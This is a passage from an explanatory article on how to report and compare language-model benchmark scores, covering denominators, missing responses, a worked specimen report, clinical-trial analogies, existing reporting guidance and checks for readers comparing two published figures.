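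| Counts from released items to scored items, with reasons and a column for each model | Comparing scores from different sets of questions |
| Duplicate rule and the number of rows it removed | Counting some questions several times |
| Scorer code, version and settings | Marking right answers wrong because of their format |
| Unusable responses by cause | Blaming a model for its host's or evaluator's faults |
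| Denominator rule | Mistaking a rate over answered questions for a rate over all questions |
| Runs per item and how they combine | Comparing one attempt with the best of several |
| Paired difference between models, with an interval | Mistaking luck for a difference in ability |
| Results under the main alternative rules | Presenting a ranking that only one rule supports |

The item list is necessary even when both scores come from the same benchmark version, because evaluators can drop different tasks, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with SWE-bench Verified. For a conditional rate, the denominator line should also give the number of cases that met the condition.

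These lines cover only how the evaluator turned responses into a score. Reproducing the responses also requires the prompt and the generation settings. For models with private weights, Berriche and colleagues also recommend giving the exact model identifier and the time of the run.

### A specimen report

To fill in the report for the invented example with 1,000 questions, suppose the released file had 1,030 rows, including 18 extra copies and 12 items with wrong reference answers. The evaluator removed these and ran each model once on the rest.

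| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the released file (version 1.2) | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| Extra copies (same text, ignoring case and spacing) | −18 | −18 |
| Wrong reference answers | −12 | −12 |
| Items run, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | −10 | −20 |
| Cut off at the token limit | −25 | −180 |
| Unreadable to the extractor (scorer version 2.1) | −10 | −60 |
| Host error after three retries | −5 | −40 |
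| Usable responses | 950 | 700 |
| Right | 760 | 595 |
| Wrong | 190 | 105 |

As before, both models gave usable responses to 680 of the questions. Suppose only A was wrong on 35 of these, only B on 42, and both on 60. The results under each of the main rules follow.

| Rule | Items | Error rate of A | Error rate of B | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count unusable responses as wrong (main rule) | 1,000 | 24.0% | 40.5% | A better by 16.5 (13.5 to 19.5) |
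| Drop unusable responses | 950 and 700 | 20.0% | 15.0% | B better by 5.0 (1.3 to 8.7) |
| Use only the common questions | 680 | 14.0% | 15.0% | A better by 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.6) |
| Worst-case bounds | 1,000 | 19.0% to 24.0% | 10.5% to 40.5% | From B better by 13.5 to A better by 21.5 |

The intervals are paired except when unusable responses are dropped, in which case the calculation treats the two samples as independent. They account only for sampling noise, not for uncertainty about which rule to use.

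The counts by cause let readers apply rules that the evaluator didn't consider. A reader who thinks every failure except host errors should count against a model can take the host errors out of the denominator. A's error rate is then 235/995, or 23.6%, and B's is 365/960, or 38.0%.

The token limit caused 180 of B's 300 losses. If a higher limit turned all 180 into right answers, B's error rate under the main rule would fall to 22.5%, below A's current 24.0%. The evaluator should therefore rerun both models' cut-off responses at the higher limit before publishing a ranking.

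On the common questions, only A is right on 42 and only B is right on 35, which produces the one-point gap. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calls the share of items on which exactly one model is right "churn" and recommends publishing it next to the gap. Singh studied compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. Developers often describe them as equivalent to the originals. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 school mathematics problems, a gap of 0.58 points, with a churn of 17.66%.

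A small gap doesn't show that two models are equally good. To claim that, an evaluator first has to state a margin m within which a difference wouldn't matter. If the true gap is zero and p_d is the churn, a paired test has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence with about

n = 8.56 × p_d / m²

items. Singh uses a factor of 6.18, but that gives only about a 60% chance, because the test has to rule out a gap of m in both directions. In the specimen, p_d is 77/680, or 11.3%, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,420 common questions. With 680, the evaluator can conclude neither that A is better nor that the models are equivalent.

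### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical journals commonly require reports of randomised trials to include a participant flow diagram, which is part of the CONSORT reporting standard. The diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed and how many they randomised. For each treatment group, it gives the number who dropped out, the reasons, and the number in the final analysis. Readers can see at once if one group lost many more people than the other.

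The first specimen table does the same for questions. Counting every item also has a counterpart in trials, where researchers usually analyse participants in the group they were assigned to, even if some stopped taking the treatment. Dropping those people could make a treatment that many can't tolerate look better than it is.

But most trials give each person only one treatment, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same questions. Separate columns don't show how many questions have usable responses from all the models. In the specimen, totals of 950 and 700 could mean anywhere from 650 to 700 questions in common, so the report has to give the actual number, 680, separately.

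Missing data also mean something different in benchmarks than in clinical trials. Researchers usually don't know how a patient who left a trial would have fared, but a model's refusal is itself a result, and it is a failure for a user who needed an answer. Evaluators can often recover other losses, for example by resending a question after a server error, whereas researchers can't repeat a patient's illness. Evaluators therefore have less excuse for many host errors in their results than researchers have for many dropouts.

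A flow diagram also can't show which answers the scorer extracted incorrectly. Pattern matching lowered Gemma-3 27B's score by 28.7 points on one type of task, although the pattern found something in practically every response. Those items would all have reached the last box of the diagram. A benchmark report therefore needs the scorer's code and a hand-checked sample as well as the counts.

### What existing guidance asks for

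Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and drew up an eight-part checklist. According to the checklist, benchmark makers should validate any automatic reading of answers for accuracy, consistency and bias, justify the sample size, and give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. If they adapt an older dataset, they should compare results on the old and new versions.

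The checklist has no item on denominators, missing responses or duplicate questions. This may be because it is mainly for benchmark designers, and responses go missing later, when someone runs a model. Designers could still prevent much of the confusion by specifying how to count missing responses.

Berriche and colleagues fill part of this gap by recommending that each benchmark release include the denominator rule, the executable extractor or judge, and statistics such as the share of invalid responses. For every benchmark, their audit gives the number of questions reported in the benchmark's paper, the number released and the number scored.

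BetterBench, a 2024 framework, collects good practices for a benchmark's whole life cycle. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compare it with other documentation schemes in *Evaluation Cards*. They judge that it partly covers what a report should contain and how to describe a benchmark, but it doesn't provide a format for recording individual runs.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard file format that records, for each evaluation run, who ran it, which model and access route they used, the generation settings, and the results. An optional second file holds the prompt, response, reference answer and score for each item. The format accepts incomplete records, but marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults. It also keeps conflicting results side by side, including LLaMA-65B's disputed MMLU scores.

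Batzner and colleagues don't mention a denominator rule or counts of missing responses in their overview of the format. A reader could often work out both from the optional file. If only the main file is available, two scores could have the same metric name and settings but different denominators. It would be a small change to add a required field for the denominator rule, along with counts of items run and scored.

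Official guidance is newer and voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The international guidance that NAAIMES published in July builds on this work and still links to the draft.

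NAAIMES asks evaluators who adjust their protocol between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on results. It also asks them to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Both practices would expose many of the scoring problems described earlier. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it is of limited help to a reader comparing two finished reports.

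### How much evaluators actually report

Reuel and colleagues checked how often basic settings were reported in a database of about 102,000 published results, which they built largely from Every Eval Ever records. The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of these and the token limit for 95.6%. The missing token limits matter especially because a low limit can cause many unusable responses.

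Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than independent evaluators did. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the independent evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

Reuel and colleagues attribute these gaps to public reporting itself. But some of the settings may be in papers or code that the import process didn't capture, so the percentages are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of what evaluators have disclosed somewhere. They also concern only whether someone could repeat a run, so a result could include every required setting and still not state its denominator rule.

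Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Of these, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% differed by more than the threshold. Many of the pairs behind the 7.2% figure probably had no directly comparable scores, so 51.9% is a better guide to how often evaluators disagree when they measure the same thing. Some of those differences may be sampling noise, which the threshold doesn't account for.

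Other reviews found similar gaps. In one, by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact figure is uncertain because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, but it would have to be far off to change the conclusion that most benchmarks use neither. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and practice may have improved since.

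Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a numerical margin set in advance or item-level outputs for the tasks it relied on, and five had too little reported information for a numerical assessment. The claims may be true, but readers can't check them.

### Good practice in use

A useful disclosure can be short, as Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified shows. The page estimates the effect of the 16 excluded tasks and gives typical reasons for excluding them, such as tests that need network access. It also says that Epoch AI changed the list of tests for one of the remaining tasks.

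The page has a dated changelog with version numbers. In February 2026 Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, upgraded the test environments and changed the token limits, which raised scores significantly. It called the result version 2.0.0, reran key models and removed older results from the default graph. In three later entries, Epoch AI describes smaller changes that it doesn't expect to affect existing scores. It could test this expectation by rescoring a few stored responses, or by rerunning one model if the change affects how responses are generated. A reason for each excluded task would also be more useful than a list of typical reasons.

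Singh's audit accounts for its own exclusions in more detail. It dropped one of its 17 initial claims, and it gives that claim's number and the inclusion rule it failed. A separate analysis of 1,707 comparisons between models measured the ratio of churn to the gap in accuracy, and excluded 145 comparisons because the gap was zero and the ratio was therefore undefined. Singh reports these separately, and in 128 of them the two models still got different items right. Without that count, readers might have assumed that the excluded pairs behaved identically.

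A benchmark report can use the same method by publishing a file with one row for each excluded result, giving the item, the model, the stage of exclusion and the reason. For the specimen, the file would need 30 rows for the filtered items and 350 for the unusable responses. Readers could then check whether the exclusions cluster in one subject or among the long questions, which they can't tell from totals alone.

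### Objections to fuller disclosure

Publishing responses can expose private test items, because responses often restate the question and developers may train on them once they are online. This risk is a good reason not to release full responses for a benchmark such as FrontierMath, but it doesn't justify withholding everything.

The evaluator can instead publish a code for each model's answer to each item, such as right, wrong, refused or cut off. If each item keeps the same identifier across models, readers can use these codes to reproduce every error rate and interval in the specimen. If the evaluator also labels each item with its group of related questions, readers can compute clustered standard errors too.

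If the identifiers are plain hashes of the question text, anyone who suspects that a question is in the test can hash it and look for a match. Combining the text with a secret key before hashing prevents this. The benchmark's owner should issue the identifiers, because two evaluators with different keys couldn't match their results. Shuffling the rows is also wise, because a company that hosts its own model may have a record of the prompts in their original order.

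Readers can't tell from right/wrong codes whether the extractor misread an answer. To check for misreadings, an independent evaluator can get confidential access to the stored responses, apply another scorer and publish only the new scores. Berriche and colleagues release aggregate scores and pipeline details in the Every Eval Ever format but withhold the content of individual questions.

A trusted institution can also hold the test data and run the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text. This approach protects the questions and tests competing models the same way. Outsiders still can't inspect the items, so published counts and exclusions matter even more.

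None of the 16 claims about compressed models in Singh's audit came with matching item-level outputs. Claims of this kind commonly rest on public benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, so secrecy also explains less of the missing data than it might seem to.

Changing the extractor, the denominator or the treatment of duplicates requires only stored responses, so evaluators can report scores under these alternative rules without the expense of running a large benchmark again. Singh, for example, expands a bare comparison of two scores into a much fuller report without any new experiment. In the specimen, the evaluator would need to rerun only the 205 cut-off responses and 45 host errors, or 12.5% of the 2,000 responses. The cut-off responses would probably cost more than average to rerun because they are long.

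Filling in forms may be a bigger obstacle. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation they must complete by hand. A harness already has most of the necessary counts, so it could produce the report automatically. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert logs from three common harnesses, including Inspect, into their own format.

Once a model is withdrawn, no one can run it on a revised benchmark, and its old responses can be rescored only if someone saved them. If no one did, item-level codes would still allow a comparison on unchanged questions. Without those codes, an evaluator might run a model that is still available through both the old and new pipelines, then adjust the withdrawn model's score by the difference. This gives a rough idea of the shift but can't settle a close ranking, because a change in pipeline can affect two models very differently.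 The practical remedy is to save responses while a model is available, even if they have to stay private.

### With only two published numbers

A reader often has just two percentages, from two companies' announcements. The following checks need little more than the announcements and a calculator.

1. Check that the scores come from the same benchmark version and subset, and that they measure the same thing. One may be a share of all questions and the other a share of attempted questions. One may also involve tools or several attempts. If the version changed, look for a rescored result for the older model.

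2. Find the number of items behind each score and check whether the score is possible. GPT-5's launch score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9%. On 500 tasks, a single run can only give multiples of 0.2%, so the score can't be one run of the full benchmark. It doesn't fit one run on the 477 tasks OpenAI used either, because 357 solved tasks give 74.8% and 358 give 75.1%. It is probably an average over several runs. With one decimal place, this check works only for benchmarks of fewer than about 1,000 items.

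3. Put both scores on the same denominator if the announcements give enough information. An accuracy over usable responses, multiplied by the share of responses that were usable, gives the accuracy over all questions. For model B, that is 85% × 0.70, or 59.5%.

4. Compare the gap with the sampling noise. For two models near 75% on 500 items, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 5.4 points to be significant. If item-level results are available, a paired comparison can usually detect a smaller one. A gap below the threshold leaves the order open.

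5. Check how many responses are missing. If both scores leave them out and the gap is g, the leader stays ahead whatever the missing answers were, as long as each model is missing a share smaller than g/(1 + g). For a gap of 5 points, that is about 4.8%.

6. Look for an evaluator who ran both models through the same pipeline. That gap is usually better evidence than the difference between two companies' own figures, although a shared pipeline can still suit one model better.

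The reader should not rank the models if the gap is within the noise, if the versions differ and nobody has rescored them, or if the denominators are unknown and the missing responses could plausibly reverse the order. A large gap can justify a ranking despite some missing details, but only if the reader can put a limit on their effect.

Suppose a reader has only the error rates, 20.0% for A and 15.0% for B. These rates don't show that B's figure leaves out 300 of 1,000 questions, far more than the 4.8% that could be left out before a 5-point gap no longer settled which model is better. The reader can still quote the results as 190 wrong out of 950 answers for A and 105 out of 700 for B, but shouldn't conclude from them that B is the better model.
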